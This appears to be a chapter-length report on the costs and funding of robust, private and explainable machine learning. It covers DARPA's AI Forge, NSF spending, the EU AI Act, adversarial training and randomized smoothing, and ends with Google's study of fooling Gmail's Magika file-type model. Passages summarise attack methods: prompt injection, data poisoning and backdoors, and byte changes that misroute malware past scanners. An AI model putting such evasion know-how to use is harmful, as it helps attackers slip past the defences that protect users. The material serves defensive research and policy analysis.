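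Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found a much lower share of papers that test explanations on people, 0.7% instead of 11%. Most of the difference probably comes from how they counted. They searched a database covering all academic fields and found 18,254 papers and preprints with terms such as "explainable AI" in the title or abstract. They then searched those titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user feedback" or "human evaluation", which left 253 papers. They read these and found that 128 had tested a method on people. They did not read the 18,001 papers excluded by the phrase search, and counted them all as having no such test.

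Suh and colleagues probably missed many such tests because their list of phrases did not include "user study", a common name for them. Moshkovitz's team checked every paper in its collection, which came from a few selective conferences. Suh's larger collection also includes papers by scientists who use explanations to make discoveries in their own field and may have no outside users to test, though Suh and colleagues think such papers are a small minority. They add that even a tenfold undercount would raise the share only to 7%. When Moshkovitz and colleagues applied their method to papers from a computer-vision conference and a language-processing conference, about 19% reported user studies. Both teams find that most papers lack a test on people, but 0.7% is a poor estimate of the share that have one.

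Tests on people can also be too weak to show much. Of the 128 papers that ran them, 13 did not say how many people took part, and some relied on only two or three experts. Suh and colleagues describe evaluations that only asked participants whether they thought the output was explainable, or had them choose between the new explanation and an obviously bad one.

The case also rests partly on a survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues of 34 researchers and practitioners who had used post-hoc explanation methods in a recent project. Of these, 44.1% (15 people) did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, the same number had trouble making the results clear to end users, and 38.2% struggled to fit explanations into their existing work. When asked why they chose a particular method, 52.9% cited ease of implementation or good documentation, while 29.4% cited rigorous research. If these answers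 are typical, practitioners could easily pass over a better method for one that is simpler to implement.

The respondents were volunteers, 70.6% from academia and 17.6% from industry. All had worked with explanation methods, so their answers can't be used to estimate how many organisations don't use them. Of the respondents, 76.5% said the method had helped moderately or significantly, which counts against the claim that explanations rarely influence real work. Moshkovitz and colleagues respond that people who found explanations useful may have been more eager to take part, and that earlier research found practitioners enthusiastic about tools they misunderstood. Experiments on users' decisions are better evidence of whether explanations help than either respondents' satisfaction or the critics' doubts about it.

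Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explanation research lacks the clear measure of progress that deep learning had, when anyone could see predictions improve on shared tests. Without such a measure, a hundred new methods may not advance the field. This is their answer to the objection that theory often follows practice, and that explanation methods might mature as deep learning did, which engineers made work long before anyone could say why it worked. They do not want to halt work on methods, and they exempt research that studies the inside of models for its own sake.

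They praise counterfactual explanations, which identify a small, feasible change that would alter a decision, because others can test whether the explanations meet their goal. The bank might tell the refused applicant that repaying £800 of card debt would get her the loan. Anyone with access to the model can check whether that is true, and the applicant can say whether she can repay that much.

### Research ahead of the threat

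People who defend the existing research on attacks reply that it has to begin before the threat arrives. Defences have kept failing for a decade, so a company can't expect to obtain a robust model as soon as it needs one. Raff and colleagues go further, saying that the research would be worth doing even if no attack ever came, because it bears on what models learn and why. Apruzzese and colleagues also accept that researchers may study attackers who know everything about a system.

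These are good reasons to fund the research, but they don't give a company a reason to buy the results. They also don't justify the balance of topics, because basic questions about why models fail apply to customer data and network traffic as well as to photographs, and criminals already have a motive to attack systems that screen for fraud and malware.

The stronger reply is that attackers change their methods. Phishers blur logos because it works. If detectors learn to read blurred logos, or the bank's staff learn to spot forged payslips, the model may become the easiest target. Raff and colleagues expect this to happen eventually at any company that improves only its ordinary security, and they want long-term plans to include robustness. In their calculation, this shift would raise p, the share of inputs that are attacks. If p grew from 1% to 5%, the accuracy worth giving up for a robust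 model would grow from 0.95 to 4.75 percentage points, even if all errors counted equally.

How soon this happens depends on how hard it is to attack a model. The contest and the phishing pages, from 2021 and 2022, involved classifiers that an attacker could fool only by trial and error or with technical skill. Anyone who can write a sentence can attack a language model that reads incoming documents. This kind of attack, called prompt injection, supports the critics' observation that attackers choose simple methods, but it weakens their assumption that attacking the model is usually the harder option.

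Companies may also be slow to react when the balance shifts. In their survey, Grosse and colleagues found no link between how much respondents knew about AI security and how far their companies restricted access to models and data. They concluded that security was not a main influence on these choices and that preventing future incidents would require regulation.

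## The view that the market underinvests and public money should fill the gap

A sound method that addresses a real threat can go unused if the company that pays for it receives too little of the benefit. On this view, companies act sensibly when they skip robust, private or explainable models, and governments should pay for some of the work.

### Who pays and who benefits

Suppose a more robust scoring model would cost the hypothetical bank £2 million a year. Part of that is lost business, because the model is less accurate and turns away some good borrowers. The rest comes from extra computing and from testing, which delays each release and lets a rival launch first. The bank would lose £1.5 million less to fraud, and other people, mainly those in whose names fraudsters take out loans, would save another £1 million. Society would be £500,000 better off, but the bank keeps its old model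 because switching would lose it £500,000.

Economists call the £1 million an externality, an effect on people who had no part in the decision. An externality alone doesn't justify a subsidy. If outsiders saved only £300,000, the total benefit would be £1.8 million, less than the robust model's cost. The argument for a subsidy therefore depends on cost figures, which many of the papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed leave out.

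Privacy protection benefits others even more. The bank loses accuracy when it trains with differential privacy, while the protection goes to past customers. A customer whose record leaks may never find out, so she can't complain or take her business elsewhere. The bank gets more of the benefit from explanations. It has to produce a clear reason for a refused applicant, who gains from it, but its engineers can also use explanations to find faults.

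The problem is worse when buyers can't check what they are buying. A bank might be choosing between two fraud detectors whose vendors both claim they are robust. One vendor has spent heavily on robustness and charges £100,000 more, while the other has spent nothing on it. Even expert reviewers have accepted defences that later failed, so the bank is unlikely to be able to tell the two products apart. It won't pay the full premium to either vendor, and the honest one eventually stops offering the better product. The economist George Akerlof described this process in 1970, using the market for used cars as his example.

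Research is also hard to fund privately because competitors can copy a published method for free. If the bank spent £5 million finding a way to cut the yearly cost of a robust model from £2 million to £1.4 million, every other bank could use the result. Each would then adopt the model without a subsidy, since it saves them £1.5 million. This is a good case for public research money, but only if the research brings the cost below what the adopter itself gains. Cheaper methods also don't help buyers who can't tell a good product from a bad one, so someone has to pay for tests and standards that all vendors can use.

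A government could instead change who bears the loss. *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), by the computer scientist Ross Anderson, compares how banks handled disputed withdrawals from cash machines. American banks had to prove that the customer was wrong, while British banks could leave the burden of proof to the customer. The American banks spent less on security and still suffered less fraud. By the same reasoning, making companies liable for leaks from their models might achieve more than a grant. But this liability could be harder to enforce, because membership inference may leave no evidence, while a disputed withdrawal appears on a bank statement.

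### Needs that governments have of their own

Some of the demand comes from governments, which pay for medical research that often needs records from many hospitals. Suppose ten hospitals each treat 40 patients with a rare disease. Together they have enough cases to train a useful model, but each would take on legal risk by sharing its files, and most of the benefit would go to patients elsewhere. Federated learning with differential privacy might let them train a joint model at lower risk. A company may see little profit in building such tools for a rare disease, so a public funder has a reason to pay for them.

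Governments also pass laws that require robustness or transparency, and companies can comply only if workable methods exist. Public funding for research is one way to develop those methods.

The military has requirements that few commercial customers share. *AI Forge*, a guide from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) for university researchers, lists several. Systems may have to act in life-or-death situations and faster than a person can supervise. They must also respect privacy boundaries, connect securely to old equipment and meet strict certification standards. DARPA argues that private industry does not focus on the resulting problems because they "lack immediate commercial payoff", which leaves them short of money and attention.

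### AI Forge

AI Forge is DARPA's attempt to fill that gap. The agency developed the programme with the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at American universities, and works closely with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. DARPA's launch announcement of 1 June, *AI Forge* (2026), lists 15 research challenges, five each on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan had called for a programme on these three subjects.

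DARPA lists privacy as a requirement, but it is not one of the programme's three thrusts. The programme therefore leaves out one of the fields where the economic argument for public funding is strongest, because the people a privacy method protects rarely pay for it.

Parts of the challenges address criticisms of earlier research. On robustness, DARPA wants researchers to state their threat models and measure performance under adaptive attack. In one challenge, it assumes that nobody can guarantee the integrity of training data gathered from the internet, and asks for ways to put a verifiable limit on how much a suspect part of the data can influence the model. Another is meant to make attacks require more computing power and money, which is closer to what the hypothetical bank wanted than a claim that nobody can break the system.

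On interpretability, DARPA asks for causal explanations, meaning experimentally testable claims about which parts of a model produced a decision. It also wants explanations suited to particular users, and benchmarks based on those users' tasks. This is close to what Moshkovitz and colleagues asked for. DARPA also warns that automating explanations could produce fluent accounts that don't match the model and lead people to trust it too much.

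Some of the goals look too ambitious for AI Forge projects, which last 12 months. One challenge is to develop groups of AI agents that are "architecturally incapable of being manipulated" into catastrophic failure, even when an attacker has taken over some of them. Researchers have spent more than a decade trying to protect individual image classifiers, with limited success.

Only US universities and military academies can lead projects. Each university may submit one proposal per cycle, according to *About AI Forge*, a page from GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website. A governing council picks some teams to present their ideas and then chooses the winners. Riverside Research, a nonprofit, handles the contracts. The first cycle capped each project's budget at $1.5 million, including salaries and overheads but not cloud computing. In an earlier request for information, DARPA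 had mentioned projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, with several awards a year.

Winners should release their results under permissive open-source licences. This fits the economic case for public funding because companies and government agencies can then use a method without each paying to develop it again.

The programme has attracted many applicants, but there is little sign yet of funded research. In late August 2026, GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes. Applications for the first cycle had already closed. The DARPA programme page lists nearly 130 responses to the request for information but no awards. Some awards may be under negotiation, since universities must agree contracts after the council chooses them.

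DARPA planned to revise the challenges every six months. According to GovSignals, the second set has nine challenges instead of 15 and adds a fourth thrust, AI assurance, which covers checking scientific results that exceed human expertise and justifying continued trust in a system as conditions change. Privacy still has no thrust of its own. The site gave 23 October as the date for publishing the next schedule. Frequent revision keeps the agenda current, but a university team's subject may have moved or disappeared by the time the team can apply again.

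AI Forge's budget is small. A US Department of War press release, which The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted as *United States*, puts it at $40 million but doesn't give the number of years covered. Even if all of it went to projects, it would pay for only 26 at the first-cycle cap. DARPA's own AI Next campaign, which began in 2018, was far larger. DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security* puts the investment at more than $2 billion, spread over many kinds of AI research.

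### How much NSF spends

NSF has funded work on trustworthy AI for years, but it does not publish a breakdown by subject. The Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organisation, tried to estimate one for fiscal years 2018 to 2022 in its analysis *Trust Issues*. Its analysts searched for AI-related grants from NSF's computing directorate, which returned about 1,000 a year. They drew 100 at random from each year, read the titles and abstracts, discarded those that weren't about AI and sorted the rest by main purpose.

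The analysts estimated that about 10% to 15% of AI funding each year went to grants whose main aim was trustworthy AI, with no clear trend. Robustness received about 6%, and interpretability and fairness about 2% each. When they also counted grants with trustworthiness as a secondary aim, the share over the whole period was roughly 18%.

Privacy-preserving machine learning grew fastest, though the published figures are inconsistent. The summary gives a rise from 0.1% to about 5%, while the main text gives a rise from under 1% in 2018 to over 6% in 2022, when privacy overtook robustness. The analysts could not explain the increase.

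Neither version is precise, because each year's figure is based on very few grants. Even if all 100 grants in a year's sample had been about AI and equal in size, finding five on privacy would be consistent with a true share of about 2% to 11%. The real samples were smaller, because the analysts removed grants that weren't about AI, and one large award could shift a year's result considerably. The five-year averages for robustness and interpretability are more reliable, but the robustness category also covers failures in unfamiliar conditions with no attacker, so less than 6% went to adversarial robustness as defined here.

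The estimate suggests that special programmes were not the main source of support. Those devoted to trustworthy AI received around $20 million a year, about 2.5% of the nearly $800 million that NSF spent on AI research. Most of the relevant grants probably came through general computing programmes, where this work competed for funding with proposals to make models more capable. The estimate can't show that NSF spent too little, because it doesn't measure what further grants would have achieved.

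The Federation of American Scientists recommended more dedicated programmes and suggested that all applicants for AI funding might explain how their project contributes to trustworthiness. Asking for this explanation would cost little, but applicants could respond by adding a paragraph about robustness to unrelated proposals.

These figures end in 2022, and public money has since become less predictable. For the 2026 fiscal year, the White House asked Congress to cut NSF's whole budget from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion. Congress rejected most of the cut, but if a similar proposal succeeds, publicly funded research that companies won't pay for will have few other sources of money.

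### Europe and Singapore

The European Union has given privacy a more prominent place. In 2022 it began funding ELSA, the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, a network of universities, research institutes and companies led by CISPA, a German centre for information security. ELSA's three main aims were to develop robustness guarantees and ways to certify them, to make collaborative training private and robust on a large scale, and to keep people in meaningful control of automated decisions. Explanation matters mostly to the third aim, as a means of supervision.

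The money came from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, which publishes calls for proposals on chosen subjects and funds the best ones. One call, in 2021, was for privacy-preserving methods that would let organisations in several countries compute jointly on personal data. This is the ten hospitals' problem, made harder by national borders. AI Forge grew out of military and intelligence needs, which may be why it puts less weight on privacy.

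Singapore has put more effort into getting companies to use existing methods. In 2022 it set up the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University with S$50 million of public money to develop technologies such as privacy-preserving computation. That year a government agency also opened a "sandbox" for privacy technology, which matches companies that have a data-sharing problem with suppliers, helps pay for pilot projects and advises on how the law applies. Companies that have never bought such a product may need this help more than further research.

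### What the EU AI Act requires

Legislation can create demand without a subsidy. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess a person's creditworthiness. The hypothetical bank's scoring model would therefore be covered if the bank operated in the EU. The bank's fraud check would not be classed as high-risk, because the Act makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud.

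Article 13 covers transparency towards the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The provider, which develops the system or puts its own name on it, must design it so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that describe the system's purpose, its known risks and the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity to expect. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe what information the system can provide to help explain its output. If the bank buys its model, these instructions go to the bank's staff, and the refused applicant has to rely on other provisions.

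Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Providers must take measures, where appropriate, against several of the attacks that researchers study, including data poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. But the article does not set the size of change r that a model must withstand, or a maximum ε for privacy. A bank could plausibly argue that manual checks and query limits are appropriate for its risks, much as Raff and colleagues advised.

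The vague wording lets the law apply to very different products, but the buyer's problem remains until technical standards define what counts as appropriate. Those standards were late, which was a major reason for postponing the duties. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by the National Law Review in July 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Under the original timetable, the duties for credit scoring would have started in August 2026.

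The Act changes the bank's calculation because a breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Adopting the robust model would become profitable if the bank in the first example expected it to save £600,000 a year in fines and legal costs. The postponement weakens that incentive for more than a year. If standards writers need better tests, research funding becomes more important in the meantime.

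### What companies already pay for

One objection is that companies already fund much of this research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have staff who study the inner workings of models, and researchers from all three helped to re-test language-model defences in 2025. Google researchers wrote *How to DP-fy ML*, the guide to differentially private training. Apple built Private Cloud Compute, which processes AI requests on servers designed so that Apple can't read the requests. A smaller company, Mace AI, is paying for a doctoral student at the University of Virginia to work on interpretability and safety, according to the UVA School of Data Science's *As AI Agents Advance, New Fellowship Backs UVA Safety Research* (2026).

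If companies would have done the work anyway, a grant only moves the cost to taxpayers. This is a real risk for AI Forge because some of its challenges have obvious commercial value. Companies that sell AI agents want to know why an agent failed after a long series of steps, and their customers will ask how they stop attackers from taking it over. DARPA tells AI companies that the programme will let them draw on top university talent. It also expects the research to speed up adoption by industry, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that there is little commercial reason to do it.

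DARPA answers that the payoff is too distant or uncertain for companies to invest now. In the founding report, it promises to complement commercial work rather than duplicate it, and hopes to reduce the risk enough for AI companies to invest later. This division of labour is reasonable for basic research and for needs such as military certification, but less convincing for problems that already lose AI companies customers.

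Supporters of public funding can also argue that companies favor work that helps them sell products. Private Cloud Compute protects a user's request while a server processes it, which Apple can advertise to people choosing a phone. It does not limit what a trained model reveals about the people in its training data, who may not be customers. A company that studies its own models may also keep the results private or concentrate on faults that affect its sales. Neither practice helps the refused applicant or a small bank that needs an independent way to compare products.

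These examples suggest that public money is most likely to help where a company has little reason to pay the full cost itself, as with shared tests, protection for people who are neither buyer nor seller, and methods that competitors can freely copy. The Federation of American Scientists writes that many lines of trustworthy AI research "may be under-incentivized" in industry. Companies rarely publish what they spend on robustness, privacy or interpretability, so outsiders cannot tell how large the shortfall is.

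## What robustness costs: adversarial training and certified defences

A bank deciding whether to pay for a robust model, or a government deciding whether to help it pay, needs to know how much accuracy would be lost and how much computing power would be needed. Adversarial training and certified defences have both survived the re-testing that broke most other defences. Adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered by an attack, has held up well but does not prove that the model is robust. Certified defences provide a proof, but it usually covers only small changes to the input, and some certified models are much less accurate.

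### Training on attacked inputs

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters θ until the average loss on the training data is small. Mądry and colleagues proposed minimising the loss that remains after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every example:

choose θ to minimise the average, over all training examples (x, y), of [ the maximum of L(θ, x + d, y) over all changes d in which no input moves by more than r ]

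The maximum depends on θ, so the worst changes shift every time training adjusts the model. A stock of adversarial examples made in advance would soon be out of date. The training program therefore attacks the current version of the model afresh for every batch of images:

1. Move each pixel by a random amount of at most r.
2. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, keeping it within r of its original value.
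3. Repeat step 2, often ten times.
4. Adjust θ to lower the loss on the altered images.

Ordinary training runs each batch forward and backward through the network once. Adversarial training adds another forward and backward pass for each attack step, because each step needs a fresh gradient. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares three standard variants that all use ten attack steps, so each batch needs eleven forward and backward passes instead of one, and training takes roughly eleven times as long.

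That figure assumes the same network and data, but robust models tend to need larger networks and more data. In one training run from the same work, accuracy on attacked test images peaked soon after the 100th pass through the data and then fell as training continued. The model was getting better at withstanding attacks on the images it had trained on, but worse at withstanding them on new images. More training images help, and researchers now produce them with image generators.

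Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, measured the effect of synthetic training images on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. Trained only on real photographs, their model correctly classified 77% of unaltered images and 57% of attacked ones. When nine in ten training images were synthetic, the figures rose to 94% and 74%. A larger network and longer training also helped. Their best model reached 75.0% accuracy under a stronger set of attacks, compared with 71.3% for their baseline, but took about 16 times as much computing, judging by the reported speeds.

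Training with a one-step attack takes much less computation than training with a multi-step attack, but it can fail badly. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) tested a one-step method on CIFAR-100, a set of images showing 100 kinds of object, with four limits on how much an attack could change an image. At the smallest limit, the one-step method classified 22.7% of attacked images correctly, against 23.8% for ten-step training. At the largest, it classified none correctly, while ten-step training reached 4.1% and a corrected one-step method reached 3.5%.

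### What the leaderboard shows

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) ranks robust image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. If someone finds a stronger attack on a model, the leaderboard uses the lower score. It generally excludes defences that hide the gradient or rely on randomness.

Each pixel has three colour values from 0 to 255. On CIFAR-10, the attacker may change each value by up to 8, or about 3% of the range. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 categories, the limit is 4. The table shows leaderboard results from spring 2026.

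| Dataset and limit | Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, r = 8/255 | Ordinary model | 94.78% | 0% |
| | Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| | Highest-ranked model | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, r = 4/255 | Ordinary model | 76.52% | 0% |
| | Highest-ranked model | 78.62% | 59.68% |

Adversarial training works against the attack it is meant for. But even the best CIFAR-10 model misclassifies more than a quarter of the images under changes a person would hardly notice, and it was trained on 300 million synthetic images, about 6,000 for every real one.

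The scores are also upper limits, because a better attack can only lower them. The model in second place on CIFAR-10 scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but an adaptive attack lowered that to 73.10%. Some higher reported scores are missing from the leaderboard, including the 75.0% of Wu and colleagues and a result in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024). The paper reports 71.0% on ImageNet for a model with about a billion parameters, trained on about a billion images. Few companies could afford to repeat that training on their own data.

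The table understates the accuracy lost to robustness. The best robust CIFAR-10 model is only about one percentage point less accurate than the ordinary model, but the ordinary model is smaller and was trained without synthetic data. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust models with better reference points. On unaltered photographs, the top robust CIFAR-10 model has an error rate of 6.3%, more than twelve times the 0.5% of the best ordinary classifier Bunzel found.

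Part of that gap comes from differences in network design. When Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, the average loss was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. For about half of the models, he used a related design because nobody had published a result for an ordinary model of the same design. The averages also include older models, which lose more than newer ones.

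These figures allow a more realistic version of the break-even calculation by Raff and colleagues, which assumed that a robust model withstands every attack. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, C the robust model's accuracy on unaltered inputs, and R its accuracy under attack. If every attack fools the ordinary model and all errors cost the same, the two models do equally well when the share of attacked inputs p satisfies

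p / (1 − p) = (A − C) / R

For the best CIFAR-10 models, p is about 7%, so the robust model is the better choice only if at least one input in 14 is an attack. If a successful attack does 100 times as much damage as an ordinary error, about one in 1,300 is enough. Hardly any business needs to classify images like those in CIFAR-10, so a company would have to measure A, C and R on its own data.

Some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable, as the loan model with 1,000 inputs shows. Suppose that customers who repay score on average 0.03 standard deviations higher on each input than those who default. One such input barely separates the two groups, but 1,000 independent ones together separate them by about 0.95 standard deviations of the total score. An attacker who can move every input by 0.05 standard deviations can shift the total by 1.6, enough to make a typical defaulter score higher than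 a typical customer who repays. A model that has to withstand this attack can't rely on those inputs, so it loses real information about who will repay.

### Other kinds of change

An attacker can make kinds of changes that weren't used in training. RobustBench also has a ranking that limits the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in colour values. On CIFAR-10, with colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the limit is 0.5. An attacker can change a single colour value by the full 0.5, 16 times as much as the other ranking allows. But changing all 3,072 colour values in an image by 8/255, which the other ranking allows, gives a distance of 1.74, more than three times this limit. Each ranking allows changes that the other doesn't, so a model may do well in one and badly in the other.

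Training against one kind of change can still give partial protection against others. The billion-parameter ImageNet model also improved on earlier results under two measures of change that its training did not target. But this protection is not guaranteed, so a company would have to test for it.

Adversarial training can make a model less accurate in ordinary bad weather. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary model classified 74% correctly, while three adversarially trained models managed 39%, 31% and 22%. Fog was an unfavourable case, and they note that adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of image damage. A carmaker choosing a camera model would still want to know how accurate it is in fog.

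Protection also weakens quickly as the permitted change to an image grows. In the 2025 study of training methods that need less computation, the ten-step method kept 47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly classified at the smallest of the four sizes of change and 11% at the largest.

### A vote among noisy copies

Randomized smoothing can provide a certificate for almost any classifier. The system makes many copies of an image and adds random noise, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, to every colour value in each copy. It then classifies the copies and returns the class with the most votes. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen et al., 2019) gave this method the certificate explained here.

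Suppose the winning class would get at least a share p of the votes if the system classified unlimited noisy copies of the image. These copies form a cloud around the image. If an attacker moves the image by a distance s, the cloud moves with it and keeps its shape. Only each copy's position along the line of the move matters, because the old and new clouds are identical in every direction at right angles to that line.

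Let t be a copy's distance from the original image along that line, counted as positive in the direction of the move. The move makes copies with a high t more common and copies with a low t rarer. Among classifiers with the same p, the worst case for the defender is therefore one that votes for the winning class on exactly the copies with t below some cut-off, because it loses the most votes.

Before the move, t follows a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ. If a share p of the copies lies below the cut-off, the cut-off must be at σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations from the centre below which a share p of a bell curve lies. After the move, the curve is centred on s. Half of a bell curve lies below its centre, so the winning class keeps its majority as long as s is below the cut-off. No attack can change the answer if

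s < σΦ⁻¹(p)

This limit is the certified radius. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28, and the radius is 0.64.

An attacker who spreads a distance of 0.64 evenly over a CIFAR-10 image can change every colour value by about 3 on a scale of 0 to 255. On a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet photograph, the same distance allows a change of less than 0.5 per value. The attacker could instead concentrate the change on a few pixels, but turning even one pixel from black to white takes a distance of 1.73, which exceeds the 0.64 that the certificate covers.

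More noise does not always give a larger radius, because the classifier has to recognise objects through it. At σ = 0.5, the noise is already half the range from black to white. If doubling σ to 1 cuts the winning share from 90% to 74%, the radius stays at 0.64.

The number of queries depends on whether the company needs only the answer or also the certificate. If 18 of 20 copies vote for one class, that class is very probably the true majority. A good certificate takes far more copies, because the system can't observe p directly and must use a value that p exceeds with high confidence. If 91% of 10,000 copies agree, p is above 0.9 with 99.9% confidence, which gives the radius of 0.64. If 91% of only 100 copies agree, the lower bound on p drops to about 0.79 and the radius to 0.40. A single certified prediction at the larger radius therefore takes about 10,000 runs of the model. A company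 can save time by spreading these runs over many processors, but it still has to pay for all of them.

Some methods, such as interval bound propagation, need no vote. Interval bound propagation follows the full range of permitted inputs through the network, layer by layer, and checks whether any result in the final range would change the answer. This replaces thousands of queries with a single pass, but it uses a lot of memory and limits the size and design of the network. The one CIFAR-10 entry that RobustBench labels as verifiably robust has a proof for 32.24% of test images at r = 8/255. AutoAttack could not push its accuracy below 32.64%, so the proof covers nearly all the images that withstood the attack. But the model classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, which would make it useless in most products.

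### What a certificate covers

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, argue that researchers often promise too much by describing certified robustness as a guarantee against adversarial examples. A certificate shows that small changes to an input won't alter the model's answer, but not that the answer is right or that nobody has already tampered with the input.

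A classifier that returns the same class for every input, always with 75% of the vote, is worthless, yet at σ = 0.5 it would get a certified radius of 0.34 on every input. An attacked image can also have a certificate. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures the strength of an attack by the certified radius around the altered image, within which the classifier keeps giving the wrong answer.

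The argument holds for a certificate read on its own, but a certificate is more useful when there is a known limit on how far an attacker can move an image. Suppose the limit is 0.5 and the image the system receives has a certified radius of 0.64. The original is within 0.5 of the received image, so it lies inside the certified region and the model would have given it the same answer. The operator still can't tell whether anyone tampered with the image, but she knows that tampering did not change the result. If the answer is wrong, the model would also have been wrong on the original. Cullen and colleagues accept that an attacker who stays within the certified limit cannot change the prediction.

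A certificate can't enforce the limit it assumes. Nobody can stop a person who uploads a photograph from altering it by more than 0.5. A limit is easier to enforce on some of the hypothetical bank's data. If the bank checks every stated income against tax records and rejects any that differ by more than 2%, an applicant can't move that input further. A proof that covers changes of 2% would then cover every misstated income that passes the check.

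The usual certificates don't cover many attacks. Rotating a photograph slightly can change thousands of pixels by large amounts, although a person sees the same object. A certificate at prediction time also doesn't protect against theft of the model or a backdoor planted in training. If a backdoored model reliably gives the attacker's chosen answer, the smoothing procedure may certify that answer.

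Cullen and colleagues argue that a missing certificate is the only reliable signal a practitioner can act on. If the votes are too close to certify the required distance, the system can withhold its answer, ask for another photograph or send the case to a person. This would also flag harmless images. The verifiably robust model on RobustBench had no proof for 28% of the images it classified correctly, so a company using it would send at least that share of those unaltered images for review. The check would catch only attackers who stop near the border between two classes. An attacker who can push the image further past the border may get a certificate for the wrong answer.

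Certificates can also help an attacker, who can use the radius to rule out changes that are too small to succeed. Cullen and colleagues therefore want companies to show certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

One reply to their paper is that partial protection is better than none. They agree that certificates can improve security, but expect buyers to mistake a limited guarantee for a complete one and neglect other safeguards. They support this prediction partly by analogy with privacy products, where companies may be tempted to use a formal guarantee as advertising. Clear labelling would address much of their concern. A vendor could state the measure of distance, the radius, the share of correct test answers that have a certificate, and the computation required, which research papers rarely compare across methods.

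Cullen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that certification projects had remained low on the standard technology readiness scale, which measures how close an invention is to practical use. They want researchers to build shared, audited code, as the open-source project OpenDP has done for differential privacy. Adversarially trained models are easier to obtain, since anyone can load one from RobustBench with a few lines of code, but these models recognise standard research photographs, not a company's own data.

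Companies seldom disclose how they train the classifiers in their products, so outsiders can't count how many use adversarial training or certified defences. Google has hardened a Gmail spam classifier against deliberately altered text, but the leaderboard scores don't show how well that classifier works. They are for images in which each colour value can change by at most 8 levels, a limit that has no equivalent for misspelled words.

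## Whether attackers of deployed systems exploit model weaknesses

How much a company should pay for a robust model depends partly on whether anyone attacks the model it already has. People often confuse three kinds of evidence about such attacks. Researchers attack live products and measure how often they succeed. They also disclose flaws that a criminal could have used, usually after the company has fixed them. Sometimes an investigator records a case in which a criminal or a state caused a victim real harm. Only recorded harm shows that attackers profit from a model's weaknesses, but it is the easiest evidence to miss, because victims may not notice a loss or may not report it.

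Attackers have caused some documented harm. For example, fraudsters got past a Chinese tax office's face recognition in a $77 million fraud, but they did not use the methods common in research papers. The best evidence on those methods comes from researchers who tried them on products.

### Malware in Gmail

In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) studied how Gmail checks attachments for malware. The team worked at Google and Google DeepMind and had Gmail's permission to attack it.

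A thorough scan takes too much time and computing power to run on every attachment, so Gmail first looks for the signatures of known malware. File-type detectors then identify each attachment's type and send it to a scanner that specialises in that type, such as PDFs or Windows programs. One of these detectors is Magika, a neural network. Google reported that Magika identified file types 12% better than earlier rules on a standard measure of accuracy, which let specialised scanners check 11% more files.

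Magika identifies a file's type, not whether the file is malicious, and its designers have said publicly that they did not mean it to resist attack. But if Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for something else, the file goes to a scanner that isn't looking for PDF malware, so the attacker doesn't have to fool the PDF scanner. The hypothetical bank would have the same problem if its fraud check ran only on applications that another program had labelled as loans, because a fraudster could avoid the check by getting his application labelled as a mortgage enquiry.

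Google had published Magika's code and parameters, and Gmail ran the same version, so the team had white-box access, which the survey by Grosse and colleagues found to be rare in industry. The team attacked 1,130 files, ten of each type that Magika recognised. Changing five bytes (a byte holds one typed letter) fooled Magika 90% of the time when the files did not have to keep working. For seven common formats, the team kept the files working and needed to change 13 bytes to reach 90%. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of any file, so 13 bytes are almost 1% of its input, however large the file is.

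Those rates measure misrouting, not malware delivery. To test the whole system, the team sent one malicious PDF, chosen because popular antivirus programs already missed it, to its own account, and it was delivered. The team also had to get around Gmail's other routing rules, and some recipients' computers might not have opened the resulting file normally. The test shows that malware could get through this way, but not how often a criminal could have succeeded, and Nasr and colleagues report no cases of criminals using the method.

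### Making the model stop being the weakest part

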